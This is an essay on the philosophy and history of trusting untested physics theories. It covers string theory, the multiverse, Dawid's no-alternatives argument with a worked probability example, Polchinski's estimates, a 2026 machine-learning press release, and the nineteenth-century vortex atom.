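# How scientists come to trust theories that cannot be tested, and what changes when AI helps write them

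## What trust in an untested theory means

Physicists usually come to trust a theory because it has passed tests. General relativity, Albert Einstein's theory of gravity, predicted how far starlight bends as it passes the Sun, and astronomers' measurements in 1919 agreed with the prediction. Support from the kind of data a theory predicts is called empirical confirmation. Some theories in fundamental physics, the study of nature's basic constituents and laws, have had no such confirmation for decades, or have it only in part, and are still widely trusted. In *Why Trust a Theory?*, a volume of essays by physicists, philosophers and historians, Dardashti, Dawid and Thébault give string theory, cosmic inflation and, to a certain extent, the multiverse as examples, and write that supporters in practice treat these theories as well established. Critics replied in two widely read books in 2006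 and 2007, and the public quarrel that followed became known as the "String Wars", as Ritson and Camilleri recount in *Contested Boundaries* (2015).

### What the theories claim

Physics rests on two theories that do not fit together. General relativity treats gravity as the curvature of space and time. The Standard Model of particle physics, a quantum theory, covers the other three forces: electromagnetism and the strong and weak nuclear forces. It leaves out gravity. This rarely matters in practice, because gravity between particles is negligible except in places such as black holes. But when theorists treat gravity with the quantum methods that work for the other forces, the calculations produce infinite quantities that the usual techniques cannot remove. Quantum gravity is the unfinished effort to find a description of gravity that avoids these infinities.

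String theory replaces point-like particles with tiny vibrating strings. Each pattern of vibration looks from afar like a different particle, and one pattern matches the graviton, the particle that would carry gravity. Because a string has length, two strings never meet at a single point, and this seems to remove the infinities. The theory works only in ten dimensions of space and time, so six of them must curl up too small to notice. They can curl up in a great many ways, each producing a world with its own particles and forces. The philosopher Frank Cabrera gives the usual figure of 10⁵⁰⁰ solutions in *String Theory, Non-Empirical Theory Assessment, and the Context of Pursuit*. Physicists call this set the landscape, and nobody knows which solution, if any, describes our universe. By 2024 theorists had begun to use machine learning to work out which particles a given shape of the curled-up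 dimensions produces, though Quanta Magazine's *AI Starts to Sift Through String Theory's Near-Endless Possibilities* (2024) noted that these were not yet the particles of our universe.

Loop quantum gravity, string theory's best-known rival, has a narrower aim. It quantises the geometry of space directly and does not unify gravity with the other forces. Ritson and Camilleri quote Carlo Rovelli, one of its founders, conceding that it is "in no better shape than string theory in making verifiable predictions".

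According to the theory of cosmic inflation, space expanded exponentially in the first instants of the universe. That would explain why space is nearly flat and looks the same in every direction. Inflation also accounts well for the faint temperature differences in the cosmic microwave background, the radiation left over from the Big Bang, so it has some support from data. The problem is that, according to *Fundamental physics asks philosophers new questions* (2025), the quantum fluctuations that produce those temperature differences also produce many other "local" universes. If each of these settles into a different solution from the string landscape, the result is a multiverse, a vast number of universes with differing physical constants.

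Its main attraction is that it might explain the cosmological constant, the energy of empty space, which conventional estimates overshoot by a factor of about 10¹²⁰. The physicist Steven Weinberg argued in 1988 that if the constant varies from place to place, galaxies and observers can form only where it is tiny. Ten years later astronomers found that the constant is small but not zero. The string theorist Joseph Polchinski (2016), in *Why trust a theory?*, counts this as a successful prediction, though he acknowledges that Weinberg's estimate was a hundred to a thousand times too large.

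### What "untestable" can mean

Probing shorter distances takes higher energies. Quantum effects in gravity should become strong at the Planck energy, √(ħc⁵/G), which is about 1.2 × 10²⁸ electronvolts. Here ħ is the reduced Planck constant, c is the speed of light and G is Newton's gravitational constant. The Large Hadron Collider, the most powerful particle accelerator yet built, has collided protons at 1.36 × 10¹³ electronvolts. The Planck energy is about 900 trillion times higher. Some string models would bring the relevant energies within a collider's reach, but they are special cases. Polchinski complained that people blame string theory for this gap, when any theory of quantum gravity faces it.

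String theory's core claim is therefore untestable in practice, because no available or foreseeable experiment can check it, although a sufficiently powerful machine could. Other universes are so far away that no signal from them can reach us, however much our instruments improve. A theory that no experiment could ever check is untestable in principle, and *Physics, Philosophy, Observers and Multiverses* (2024) puts every detailed model of a multiverse in this class. Even so, there might be some reason to believe in other universes. If inflation kept passing tests in the part of the universe we can see, and if it could not be true without producing other universes, some of its support might carry over to them. *Fundamental physics asks philosophers new questions* raises the question of whether it does, but leaves it open.

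A theory with enough adjustable parts can also escape refutation even when its predictions can be tested. *The dangers of non-empirical confirmation* (Rovelli, 2016) lists things that string theorists predicted and nobody found: a negative cosmological constant, departures from Newton's inverse-square law below a millimetre, black holes at the Geneva collider, and the partner particles that supersymmetry requires. Rovelli argues that the theory survived because it is "so flexible" that theorists can adjust it after each failure.

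Probability theory makes this precise. Let T be a framework with many solutions s, and E an experimental result. The probability that T gives to E is an average over the solutions:

P(E | T) = Σₛ P(s | T) × P(E | T, s)

The result E favours T over a rival R only to the extent that P(E | T) exceeds P(E | R). When the solutions of T together allow almost any outcome, P(E | T) is modest whatever happens, and no single result changes opinion much. Rovelli adds that failures should still count. Finding supersymmetric particles would have raised confidence in string theory, so not finding them must lower it. That is correct as a rule of probability, but the size of the drop depends on how probable the theory made the particles. Working that out requires the weights P(s | T), which nobody has been able to calculate.

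### Pursuit, credence and acceptance

When a physicist speaks of trusting a theory, the word may refer to any of several attitudes. Pursuit means working on a theory because it looks promising. Credence is the probability a person gives to its being true. Acceptance means treating it as established, so that other work can build on it without further argument. The philosopher Larry Laudan separated the appraisal of theories for pursuit from their appraisal for acceptance in the 1970s, a distinction that *Rationally warranted promise* takes up and refines. (Usage varies. Cabrera applies "acceptance" to the working commitment that goes with pursuit, close to the opposite of Laudan's sense.)

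For much of the nineteenth century, many chemists used John Dalton's atomic theory in their research while declining to accept it, as Whitt (1990) describes in *Theory Pursuit*. Cabrera explains why this is reasonable. Scientists can decide to work on a theory but can't simply decide to believe it. It makes sense for them to work on both general relativity and quantum mechanics, although the two contradict each other in their present forms and so cannot both be true. They can also pursue an idea that is still too vague to be true or false.

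Cabrera points out that physicists profitably pursue theories they know to be false, including models with deliberate simplifications, so a theory does not need a minimum credence, say 10 or 20 per cent, to be worth years of work. Credence can still matter in choosing what to pursue, as it did for Polchinski. In *String theory to the rescue* (2015) he started from an even chance that there is a multiverse, then halved the probability of there being none three times, once for each further piece of evidence. This left about 6 per cent for no multiverse and 94 per cent for a multiverse. When the figure drew ridicule, he explained that he needed a best estimate every day to decide where to put his effort, and that he was not claiming a discovery. His calculation is flawed, because multiplying the factors assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent, and *Conceptual Challenges on the Road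 to the Multiverse* (2019) points out that they are not.

Disputes go wrong when one side talks about one attitude and the other side hears another. Cabrera's example is a sentence by Peter Woit, a mathematician at Columbia University and the author of one of the two critical books. Woit was surprised that Leonard Susskind and other leading theorists did not take the lack of predictions as a reason to give up string theory, and instead chose to believe that it must be true. This runs together pursuit, which ends when a theory is given up, and credence, which is how strongly someone believes it. A physicist could put string theory at 30 per cent, work on nothing else, and refuse to call it established, without contradiction. Against such a person, the lack of predictions is an argument about how many physicists should spend their careers on the theory, which depends partly on cost and on what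 else they could be doing.

Cabrera thinks this confusion explains much of the String Wars. It can't explain all of the disagreement, because some of it is about credence. The philosopher Richard Dawid defends non-empirical confirmation, which is support drawn from facts about the research process, such as a long search that found no rival. He has said explicitly that he is offering reasons to believe a theory. In *String theory can survive even without empirical evidence*, Dawid observes that string theorists now tend to justify their work as worth pursuing, after the overconfidence of the 1990s.

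### A press release from 2026

The King's College London press release *String theory finally testable with power of AI*, published on 5 August 2026, said a study had "robustly proved" for the first time that string theory can be tested. David Marsh, one of the physicists, said in it that the popular understanding that the theory cannot be tested "is no longer true".

*Bayesian inference on Calabi–Yau moduli spaces and the axiverse* (Jain, Sheridan and colleagues, 2025) addresses a narrower question. If string theory is true and an experiment finds an axion, a hypothetical light particle that could make up dark matter, which shapes of the six curled-up dimensions would fit? The team simulated two detections. An axion of 20 billionths of an electronvolt, within range of the DMRadio experiment, would reveal little or nothing about the shape. One of 6 millionths, within range of the ADMX experiment,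 would reveal more, but in the simplest family the team examined closely, about 90 per cent of the shapes have the features needed to accommodate it. The press office's phrase "only a subset" of models was true, but in that family the subset included most shapes. More complicated shapes tend to produce heavier axions of this kind, so the full range of shapes could accommodate either discovery.

The team also used real measurements of the microwave background and of distant hydrogen gas. These disagree slightly, and a very light axion making up a few per cent of dark matter or less would reconcile them. For one shape, chosen because earlier work had found it promising, the data sharply narrowed the possible sizes of its internal dimensions. But the same analysis with a single axion and no string theory gave a result consistent with this one. In terms of the formula above, the team worked out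 how the data would shift the weights on different solutions s. They did not compare P(E | T) with P(E | R), which would bear on string theory itself, but left that to future work. Jain and colleagues call their results "tentative progress" towards that comparison. Testing a class of models in this way is useful because it can eliminate some of them. If it eliminated all of them, the theory would be in trouble, but this study comes nowhere near that.

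The claim to be first also had a precedent. In 2010, *Scientists Say They Can Now Test String Theory*, in Universe Today, reported a claim by a team led from Imperial College London that it could test the theory through a prediction about entangled quantum particles. The experiment would have checked a piece of mathematics borrowed from string theory, but could not have shown whether particles are strings.

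Marsh explained the "power of AI" in a comment under the blog post *HEP-TH and AI* (2026), where Woit had called the press release a scam on the public. Marsh said that no AI agent wrote the paper and that "The 'AI' is really ML", meaning machine learning. The method, a normalising flow, trains a neural network to turn a simple bell-shaped distribution into a complicated one, after which drawing samples takes almost no computation. It played only a supporting part, since the simulated ADMX detection and the fit to cosmological data both used Markov chain Monte Carlo, a much older sampling technique. Marsh also told Woit and another critic that they had fallen for his "bait", which suggests that he expected the wording to provoke them.

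### Credibility cues and what could show their worth

Readers of that announcement saw a well-known university, a respected journal (*Physical Review D*) and the word "AI" before any physics. These are credibility cues, features other than a test result that make people trust a theory. String theory has several strong ones. Ritson and Camilleri mention its many Nobel laureates and its institutional dominance, which Lee Smolin, the other critical author, blames for closing off alternatives. Mathematical elegance is another cue, but an unreliable one, since one theorist has called string theory beautiful and Woit has called it ugly. A lack of rivals is also a cue, and supporters call string theory the only game in town, but Rovelli notes that supporters of loop quantum gravity say the same of their theory, with each group starting from its own assumptions.

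A cue is evidence for a theory only if it turns up more often with true theories than with false ones. *Conceptual Challenges on the Road to the Multiverse* cites the warning example of SU(5), a theory that Howard Georgi and Sheldon Glashow proposed in 1974 to unify the three forces other than gravity. It grew out of the best physics of its day, it was elegant and popular, and no alternative came close in appeal. But it predicted that protons decay, and when physicists looked for the decay they did not find it. The model was wrong. This failure shows that such cues can mislead even in combination, but finding out how often they do requires many cases and several kinds of evidence.

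Philosophical argument can show whether a cue could carry information about truth and under what assumptions, but not whether those assumptions hold for a given theory. The historical record is the natural place to check them, because it contains theories that people trusted early and tested later. But it is subject to selection bias, since historians know the famous successes and failures far better than the ideas that disappeared. Interviews and surveys collect what physicists say they believe and why, though the answers depend on whether respondents take "trust" to mean pursuit or credence. Counts of papers, citations and jobs avoid that ambiguity by measuring only pursuit, so they can't distinguish a field that grew for good reasons from one that grew because it was fashionable.

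Experiments on readers and referees can isolate a cause by changing one cue, such as the author's name, and comparing verdicts on the same text. But they measure quick judgements, often by people with little stake in the matter, whereas a physicist's trust in string theory may have formed over twenty years among colleagues who share it. Evidence about theories that come from AI has a similar gap. Individual cases show what can happen but not how often. Controlled tests give rates, but only for the AI systems tested, and mostly on problems with known answers, which untestable theories don't have.

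## Philosophical arguments for and against trust without tests

Philosophers have examined a lack of rival theories more closely than any other credibility cue. The philosopher Richard Dawid made it central to his case for non-empirical confirmation in a 2013 book on string theory. Many of his critics accept that such evidence has some weight. They mostly disagree with him about how much weight it has and whether physicists can know this.

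### Three arguments with a shared premise

Dawid (2017), in *The Significance of Non-Empirical Confirmation in Fundamental Physics*, defends three arguments. One is the no-alternatives argument, in which scientists search long and hard for another solution to a problem, find none, and take this as a sign that their theory is right.

The argument from unexpected explanatory coherence applies when a theory built to solve one problem turns out to solve others. Physicists developed string theory around 1970 to describe the strong nuclear force, and then found that it also described gravity. Polchinski also cites a calculation by Andrew Strominger and Cumrun Vafa, who used string theory to count the internal states of certain black holes. Their count agreed with the entropy that Jacob Bekenstein and Stephen Hawking had derived by other means.

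The track-record argument, which Dawid calls meta-inductive, appeals to earlier theories of the same kind that later passed their tests.

All three arguments depend on the claim that few theories could satisfy both the existing data and the constraints physicists place on an acceptable theory. If few are possible, a search for another will probably fail. If there are fewer possible theories than problems, each theory has to solve several. And if physicists in a field have usually had few theories to choose from, the ones they chose should usually have turned out right.

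Dawid concedes that each argument is weak alone. A failed search for alternatives may show only that the searchers were not clever or diligent enough. A good record is little evidence for a new theory unless the new theory resembles the old ones. One theory may solve several problems because the problems have a common source, in which case a rival could solve them equally well. He claims the arguments give significant support only together, and he thinks string theory needs all three.

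Dawid leaves elegance out of this scheme because nobody can measure it and because he considers its link to success a dogma that no observation supports. The second reason is weaker because historians could check whether elegant theories have passed tests more often than ugly ones, and Dawid uses the same kind of check to defend the no-alternatives argument. He also rejects the philosopher Dean Rickles's suggestion that a theory deserves trust for generating new mathematics, since a nineteenth-century mathematician could have done productive work on spaces of very many dimensions because they seemed physically unrealistic.

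The scheme can also count against a theory. In 1983 Mordehai Milgrom proposed Modified Newtonian Dynamics, or MOND, which explains how stars move in galaxies without invoking dark matter. De Baerdemaeker and Dawid found that its supporters' arguments fail. The claim that MOND has no alternatives relies on demands about falsifiability or explanation that have no bearing on whether a theory is true, and the appeal to its unexpected successes fails because a known alternative exists. But most cosmologists were already sceptical of MOND, and it would be more impressive if the scheme rejected a theory that most experts trust.

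### The no-alternatives theorem

Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger (2014), in *The No Alternatives Argument*, turned the argument about rivals into a theorem of probability. It uses four variables:

- T: the theory is empirically adequate, meaning that it agrees with all past and future observations.
- F: scientists have searched and found no alternative.
- Y: the number of alternatives that exist, whether or not anyone has thought of them.
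- D: the difficulty of finding one, which covers the hardness of the problem as well as the scientists' abilities and tools.

An alternative counts only if it meets the accepted theoretical constraints, fits the existing data and makes different predictions about future experiments. Changing a parameter's value does not make a new theory. The theorem concerns empirical adequacy because the count would be infinite if it included rivals that differ only in ways no observation could reveal.

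F is not something the theory predicts, since string theory implies nothing about what physicists will fail to invent. It can bear on T only through Y. The theorem needs five conditions:

- For anyone who already knew the number of rivals, the failed search would carry no further information about T.
- The number of rivals is independent of the difficulty of finding one.
- A larger number of rivals never makes a failed search more likely, and greater difficulty never makes it less likely.
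- A larger number of rivals never makes the theory more likely to be adequate.
- There are at least two possible numbers of rivals, both with non-zero probability, for which the smaller number makes a failed search and the theory's adequacy strictly more likely.

It follows that P(T | F) > P(T), so the failed search raises the theory's probability. To see why, write yᵢ for the probability that there are i rivals, dⱼ for the probability of difficulty j, tᵢ for the chance that the theory is adequate given i rivals, and fᵢⱼ for the chance of a failed search given both. Then:

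P(T and F) − P(T) × P(F) = ½ Σᵢ Σₖ Σⱼ dⱼ yᵢ yₖ (tᵢ − tₖ)(fᵢⱼ − fₖⱼ)

Neither bracket can be negative when i is smaller than k, and neither can be positive when i is larger, so no term is negative. The last condition guarantees that at least one term is positive. The result still holds if the number of rivals might be infinite, as long as this is not certain. *A note on “The no alternatives argument”* (2014) proves the result without the second condition.

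The theorem does not specify the size of the increase. Vasudev Menon (2019), in *On the viability of the No Alternatives Argument*, objects that it cannot guarantee more than a negligible increase and is therefore useless for Dawid's purpose.

### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that a theory has 0, 3 or 20 rivals that nobody has thought of, and that exactly one theory in the whole set is right, with each equally likely to be the right one. A thorough search explores many different ideas, while in a narrow search nearly everyone works on the same theory.

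| Unknown rivals | Probability | Chance that the theory is right | Chance that a thorough search misses all rivals | Chance that a narrow search misses all rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 1/4 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| 20 | 0.3 | 1/21 | 0.01 | 0.8 |

Before any search, the credence in the theory is 0.2 × 1 + 0.5 × 1/4 + 0.3 × 1/21, or about 0.34. A thorough search finds nothing with probability 0.2 + 0.15 + 0.003 = 0.353. The probability that it finds nothing and the theory is right is about 0.238, so the new credence is 0.238 / 0.353, or about 0.67. For the narrow search, the new credence is 0.324 / 0.89, or about 0.36. The narrow search would probably have found nothing in any case, so its failure provides almost no evidence.

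Physicists rarely know whether their search for alternatives was broad or narrow. If the two are equally likely, finding no alternative raises the credence in the theory from 0.34 to 0.45, but it also raises the probability that the search was narrow from 0.5 to 0.72. Dawid and colleagues acknowledge that a failed search may be stronger evidence that the problem is too hard for current science than it is for the theory.

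The track record is meant to help here. If earlier theories without known rivals kept passing their tests, the searches for rivals were probably thorough. Suppose this record makes a thorough search nine times as likely as a narrow one. The credence after finding no rivals is then about 0.61.

The starting probabilities matter too. A sceptic might give one chance in a thousand to the theory having no rivals, and think that otherwise the rivals are so numerous that the theory has practically no chance. Using the table's figures for 20 rivals, a thorough search would raise the sceptic's credence from 0.1 to about 9 per cent, and a narrow one to only about 0.13 per cent. Menon objects that a significant result requires implausibly tuned starting probabilities. Dawid (2021), in *Does the No Alternatives Argument need Gerrymandering to Be Significant?*, replies that the necessary values are plausible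 in a successful research field. This is reasonable, but it makes the no-alternatives argument depend heavily on the field's past success.

### The assumptions behind the count

The example gave each theory in the set an equal chance of being right. van Basshuysen (2015), in *Dawid et al.'s [2015] No Alternatives Argument* attacks this step and the theorem's condition that having more rivals never makes a theory more likely to be right. He argues that scientists have reasons for holding a theory, so it should not be given the same chance as ideas nobody has formulated. He concludes that the proof can persuade only people who already accept non-empirical evidence.

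Van Basshuysen's objection to equal chances is fair, but the theorem needs only the weaker condition. His numerical counterexample to that condition, in which one of ten competing hypotheses drops out, fails because he adjusts the other nine twice for the same loss.

Rovelli's point that string theorists and loop theorists each see their own theory as the only option is a stronger objection, because the assumptions behind either claim may be wrong. The equal chances in the example rest on the assumption that one of the theories in the set is right. If there is only an even chance that the constraints defining the set hold in nature, the initial credence falls to 0.17 and the thorough search raises it to 0.34. Further searching can never raise it above 0.5, because searching among theories that meet the constraints does not test the constraints.

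Dawid again appeals to the track record. String theory grew out of quantum field theory, the framework of particle physics, and inherits its constraints. According to a review of his book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he argues that theories in that tradition which lacked known alternatives and unified different phenomena correctly predicted the next generation of results. One of his examples is the electroweak theory, which unites electromagnetism with the weak force. The reviewer asks whether string theory in its present form still belongs to the tradition, since its methods are far removed from those of quantum field theory. Dawid himself calls the comparison "particularly tricky", because string theory is much harder than its predecessors and much less well understood. He takes its unexpected explanations as a sign that physicists still understand the area well enough to judge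 what is possible there.

The philosopher Cristin Chall thinks the track-record argument adds nothing to the ordinary support a theory inherits from its predecessor. When the predecessor passes a test, scientists already credit the ideas the two theories share. Chall also argues that Dawid's three arguments depend on one another, so the failure of one casts doubt on them all.

A partial reply is possible, because physicists' track record can be evidence about how well they search as well as about the particular ideas they reuse. But counting the electroweak theory's success twice, once as support for shared principles and again as support for the searchers, would overstate its value. The reliability of the record depends on cases such as the Higgs particle and supersymmetry, which physicists trusted before they could test them.

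History can also be evidence against Dawid. In *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), the philosopher Kyle Stanford described the problem of unconceived alternatives. He argued that scientists have repeatedly failed to think of alternatives to their theories that the evidence of their day supported equally well and that later scientists adopted. Today's scientists are probably in the same position.

Dawid has two replies. One is that Stanford's worry, if applied without limit, would also undermine tested theories. In the late 1990s two teams measured the brightness of distant exploding stars and concluded that the expansion of the universe was accelerating. The data were clear, but ruling out other explanations took years. Dawid points out in *Non-Empirical But Scientific* (*Inference*, 2017) that the consensus on acceleration required a step from "no convincing alternative is in sight" to "none exists".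 Ordinary confirmation could not work if scientists were never justified in taking that step.

He is right that the step is unavoidable, but it need not carry the same weight without data. Astronomers kept collecting new kinds of evidence that could have revealed a rival explanation. Dawid's account gives those data much of the credit, and string theorists have no comparable data.

His other reply is to claim only that a theory is viable, meaning that it agrees with all the data that could be collected within a given range, such as energies up to a certain level. Newton's mechanics is viable at everyday speeds, even though relativity replaced it. A rival that differs only outside the range does not undermine a theory's viability. This reply helps least with string theory, which makes few distinctive predictions at energies physicists can reach, so its viability there means little. Its distinctive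 claims concern higher energies, where unconceived rivals matter most.

### Polchinski's 98.5 per cent

Polchinski put a number on unexpected explanations. *String theory to the rescue* lists five features that he thought nobody could have anticipated:

- String theory removes the infinities at short distances.
- General principles completely fix its dynamics.
- It derives physics from geometry.
- It is equivalent, in certain settings, to a quantum theory without gravity.
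- It solves puzzles about the quantum mechanics of black holes.

He counted the multiverse as a sixth success, because of the cosmological constant.

In a follow-up paper, Polchinski allowed a factor of two for each item and put the probability that string theory is correct at 98.5 per cent. He did not show the calculation, but the figure is consistent with starting at even odds and doubling them six times, which gives 64 to 1, or 64/65. He added that his own estimate was higher, at over "3 sigma", which corresponds to about 99.7 per cent.

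Like his estimate for the multiverse, the multiplication assumes that the items are independent, so that each is as probable given the others as it would be alone, both if string theory is right and if it is wrong. Polchinski's account contradicts this. He writes that the uniqueness of the theory "forces" extra dimensions on physicists, and the geometry comes from those extra dimensions. He presents the multiverse as a consequence of those two features. Some of the progress on black holes also follows from the equivalence between theories with and without gravity, which shows that evaporating black holes obey ordinary quantum mechanics.

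On this reading there are about three separate pieces of evidence. The table uses his factor of two with different numbers of pieces and different starting credences.

| Independent pieces | Starting from 50% | Starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 98.5% | 88% |
| 3 | 89% | 47% |
| 1 | 67% | 18% |

The factor of two is also a guess. The features are mathematical properties of string theory, which would have them even in a universe without strings. They are evidence only if physicists would have been less likely to find such a well-behaved theory if it were wrong, and nobody knows how much less likely. The list also includes nothing that counts against the theory, and Rovelli singled out the 98.5 per cent as an example of believers holding on despite bad results.

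Polchinski soon stopped defending the arithmetic. He wrote that the point was the physics, that Bayesian analysis was "not even one percent of the point", and that he could not regard string theory as a discovery while physicists did not yet know its full form.

### What "confirmation" means

Part of the dispute is over the word "confirm". In Bayesian philosophy, evidence confirms a claim if it makes the claim any more probable. Rovelli's example is that seeing one Chinese person in Piccadilly Circus "confirms" that most Londoners are Chinese. To physicists and the public, a confirmed theory is one they can rely on, and Rovelli accuses Dawid of blurring the two meanings. He says some string theorists were all too happy to hear that their theory had plenty of confirmation.

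The cosmologists George Ellis and Joseph Silk complained in Nature in 2014 that theorists were trying to exempt their ideas from testing. They argued that an untestable theory is not science and called for a conference on the matter, which took place in Munich a year later. Polchinski, Rovelli and Dawid wrote papers for it.

Dawid replied that non-empirical confirmation is never conclusive. He knows of no case in any field where it has settled a question, and he expects none in physics. He invites readers who dislike the word "confirmation" to say "assessment" instead. This removes much of his disagreement with Rovelli, who agrees that theorists have always used such arguments to make preliminary judgments about theories. Rovelli notes that Kepler trusted Copernicus's system before it predicted better than Ptolemy's.

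In *Who Needs Non-Empirical Confirmation?*, the physicist who writes the blog 4gravitons doubts that string theorists need such confirmation, because most of them use the theory as a tool for studying other quantum theories, and almost none of their work assumes that it describes the world. If so, there is little misplaced trust to worry about. Dawid's answer to this kind of argument is that the purpose of fundamental physics is to gain knowledge. In his view, a well-founded probability is worth having for its own sake, as with the probability that a comet killed the dinosaurs.

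The multiverse is a harder case for him. Ellis and Silk offered unimodular gravity as another way to deal with the cosmological constant. This variant of Einstein's theory takes the constant's value from measurement. Polchinski replied that it does not solve the problem, because it explains neither why the constant is small nor why it is not zero. Whether the multiverse has rivals therefore depends on what one requires a theory to explain.

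If physicists one day test string theory, the result will show whether their earlier trust was justified, and so whether non-empirical arguments work. Dawid admits that no such check is possible for universes we cannot observe. One could accept the method there because it has worked in our universe, or refuse to apply it where nothing can correct it. In the Inference letter, he says he has "no clear suggestion" as to which is right. In his reply there, Ellis agreed that support can build up for a theory before any observation, and gave gravitational waves as an example. He also agreed with Dawid's admission about the multiverse.

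### Can mathematics rule out the rivals?

A failed search for rival theories may reflect only the limits of the searchers, so a proof that no rivals exist would be better. Some physicists have been working towards one with a method called the bootstrap. They start from general principles, such as the requirements that probabilities add up to one and that the laws of physics look the same to all observers in steady motion, and try to work out which scattering amplitudes are possible. These amplitudes are the formulas that give the probabilities of different outcomes when particles collide.

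In 1968 Gabriele Veneziano wrote down the amplitude that theorists later recognised as describing strings:

A(s, t) = Γ(−s)Γ(−t) / Γ(−s−t)

Here s is the square of the collision energy, t measures the momentum the particles exchange, and Γ extends the factorial beyond whole numbers. A similar formula, the Virasoro–Shapiro amplitude, describes closed strings, which include the graviton.

*Strings from Almost Nothing* (Cheung, Remmen and colleagues, 2025) derives both formulas from a short list of assumptions. An amplitude becomes infinite at energies where the colliding particles can form a heavier one, and the strength of each infinity, called its residue, depends on t. The paper first shows from general principles that the residues at high energies must be zero at certain values of t. It then assumes ultrasoftness, meaning that the amplitude falls faster than any power of the energy as the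 energy grows, once the exchanged momentum is large enough. It also assumes minimal zeros, meaning that the residues are zero only where consistency requires it. Under these assumptions, the particles' masses squared must rise in step with their spins, as they do for a vibrating string, and the string amplitudes are the only ones possible.

The result depends heavily on its assumptions. The first, ultrasoftness, excludes ordinary quantum field theories from the start. Cheung and colleagues call minimal zeros their "least conservative condition" and accept that additional zeros are not inconsistent. Theorists already know of other formulas with the same masses and high-energy behaviour as Veneziano's. The proof also covers only tree-level amplitudes, a first approximation that leaves out further quantum corrections.

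An earlier argument for uniqueness shows the risk of missing alternatives. In 2017 Simon Caron-Huot and colleagues based their argument on a property of the zeros that they conjectured to be universal. By 2023 theorists had found that it often fails. The alternatives they had missed were mathematical, and finding them took about six years.

Work in 2026 has tried to replace such assumptions with better-motivated ones. *Analytic Bootstrap of the Veneziano Amplitude* (2026) gives proofs, each from a different set of conditions, that Veneziano's formula is the only amplitude that satisfies them. For closed strings, *Infrared Consistency and the Uniqueness of String Amplitudes* (2026) starts from supergravity, which combines Einstein's gravity with supersymmetry, and imposes consistency conditions at low energies. These conditions restrict the first few coefficients of the amplitude to small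 regions around string theory's values. Adding a conjecture about the amplitude's form leaves only the Virasoro–Shapiro formula, but nobody has yet derived that conjecture.

Such proofs improve on a failed search for rivals because they do not depend on anyone's cleverness and they show which conditions a rival would have to violate. But they do not settle how likely string theory is. In the 2025 result, only string amplitudes satisfy the conditions, so believing the conditions means believing the amplitudes. The proof should therefore raise someone's credence in string theory only if they had thought the conditions more probable than the theory. It also concerns how particles scatter off one another, and does not determine which of the theory's many solutions describes our universe.

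In his latest statement of his position, an essay on how string theory can survive without evidence, Dawid writes that progress towards a complete theory has slowed. He claims only that the arguments for string theory's viability "don't look weaker today than 25 years ago". But by his own theorem, another 25 years without a convincing rival should have made the case stronger, unless the search was so narrow that physicists learned little from it.

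Oriti (2017), in *No alternative to proliferation*, argues that having many competing theories matters most when tests are scarce, and calls it the only remedy for the degeneration of research programmes. Dawid (2020), replying to critics in *Meta-Empirical Confirmation*, agrees at least in part, arguing that taking non-empirical support seriously is a reason to pursue rival programmes, not suppress them. In the worked example, finding no rival raises credence in the theory by 33 percentage points when physicists have explored many ideas, but by fewer than three when nearly all of them have worked on the same one.

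## What became of theories that were trusted before they were tested

A few well-documented cases allow a rough check of Dawid's track-record argument. The least familiar is the vortex atom, which leading British physicists pursued for about thirty years.

### The vortex atom

In 1858 the German physicist Hermann von Helmholtz published theorems about an ideal fluid, which has no friction and cannot be compressed. Any rotating part of such a fluid forms a tube that either closes on itself in a ring or ends at the fluid's boundary. Nothing that happens in the fluid can create or destroy the tube, and its strength, which is its cross-section multiplied by its speed of rotation, never changes. In January 1867 Peter Guthrie Tait, a professor in Edinburgh, illustrated this with smoke rings fired from two boxes. The rings glanced off each other without touching and then quivered, and they wriggled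 away from a knife, as Silliman (1963) recounts in *William Thomson*.

Tait had put on the display for William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, who within weeks proposed that atoms are vortex rings in a perfect fluid that fills all space. Kelvin disliked the usual picture of atoms as tiny hard bodies, because it explained the properties of matter only by giving atoms the same properties. A vortex ring would be permanent without being hard. It would also vibrate at definite frequencies, which might explain why each element emits light of particular colours. Sodium emits a close pair of yellow lines, so Kelvin suggested that its atom was two linked rings.

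Much of the vortex atom theory's appeal was mathematical. *The Vortex Atom* (Kragh, 2002) quotes James Clerk Maxwell's praise for a theory with nothing to adjust. Once a vortex ring is moving, the equations of the fluid fix all its properties, whereas supporters of other atomic theories could invent a new force for each new phenomenon. Oliver Lodge called the theory beautiful and said it almost deserved to be true. Albert Michelson thought in 1903 that it "ought to be true even if it is not".

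More than a dozen mathematicians and physicists in Britain, most of them trained at Cambridge, worked on vortices in the last quarter of the nineteenth century. Kelvin's authority helped make it possible to build a career on the subject. Few people outside Britain and the United States took it up, and most chemists ignored it.

J. J. Thomson, who was not related to Kelvin and later discovered the electron, did the most to connect the theory to real data. In a prize essay published in 1883, he calculated that up to six vortices spaced evenly around a circle are stable, but seven are not. He supposed that each ring in an atom could form one chemical bond, so no atom in a gas could bond with more than six others. This agreed with the compounds then known. But the scheme also gave nitrogen and phosphorus one bond each, which chemists knew was wrong.

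Gases were a worse problem. A vortex ring slows down as it gains energy, so if Thomson's theory were right, the molecules of a hot gas would move more slowly than those of a cold one. Osborne Reynolds pointed out in 1883 that sound cannot travel faster than the molecules carrying it, yet sound speeds up as a gas gets hotter. Gravity was another problem. Tait had written in 1876 that physicists must reject the theory if anyone showed that it could not explain gravity. Nobody showed this, but nobody managed to explain gravity with the theory either. William Hicks came closest, using hollow rings that pulsate, but his formula implied a second kind of matter that would repel the ordinary kind.

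Supporters responded by changing the ring, trying hollow cores, spheres and spirals, and Hicks admitted that this made the theory somewhat less simple. In 1896 George FitzGerald answered the objection about sound by supposing that the surrounding fluid was more complicated than anyone had assumed. Kragh remarks that the theory could also have accommodated a different atomic weight for chlorine, and Rovelli makes much the same complaint about string theory.

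In about 1887, Kelvin gave up his theory that atoms are vortex rings in the ether. He had failed for years to prove that the rings were stable, and he saw no way to derive magnetism or gravity from them. J. J. Thomson had stopped working on the theory by 1890, and Hicks published the last attempt to develop it in 1898. No experiment had clearly refuted it. Kragh calls this "abandonment by exhaustion", though theories based on the electron were also replacing the vortex theory.

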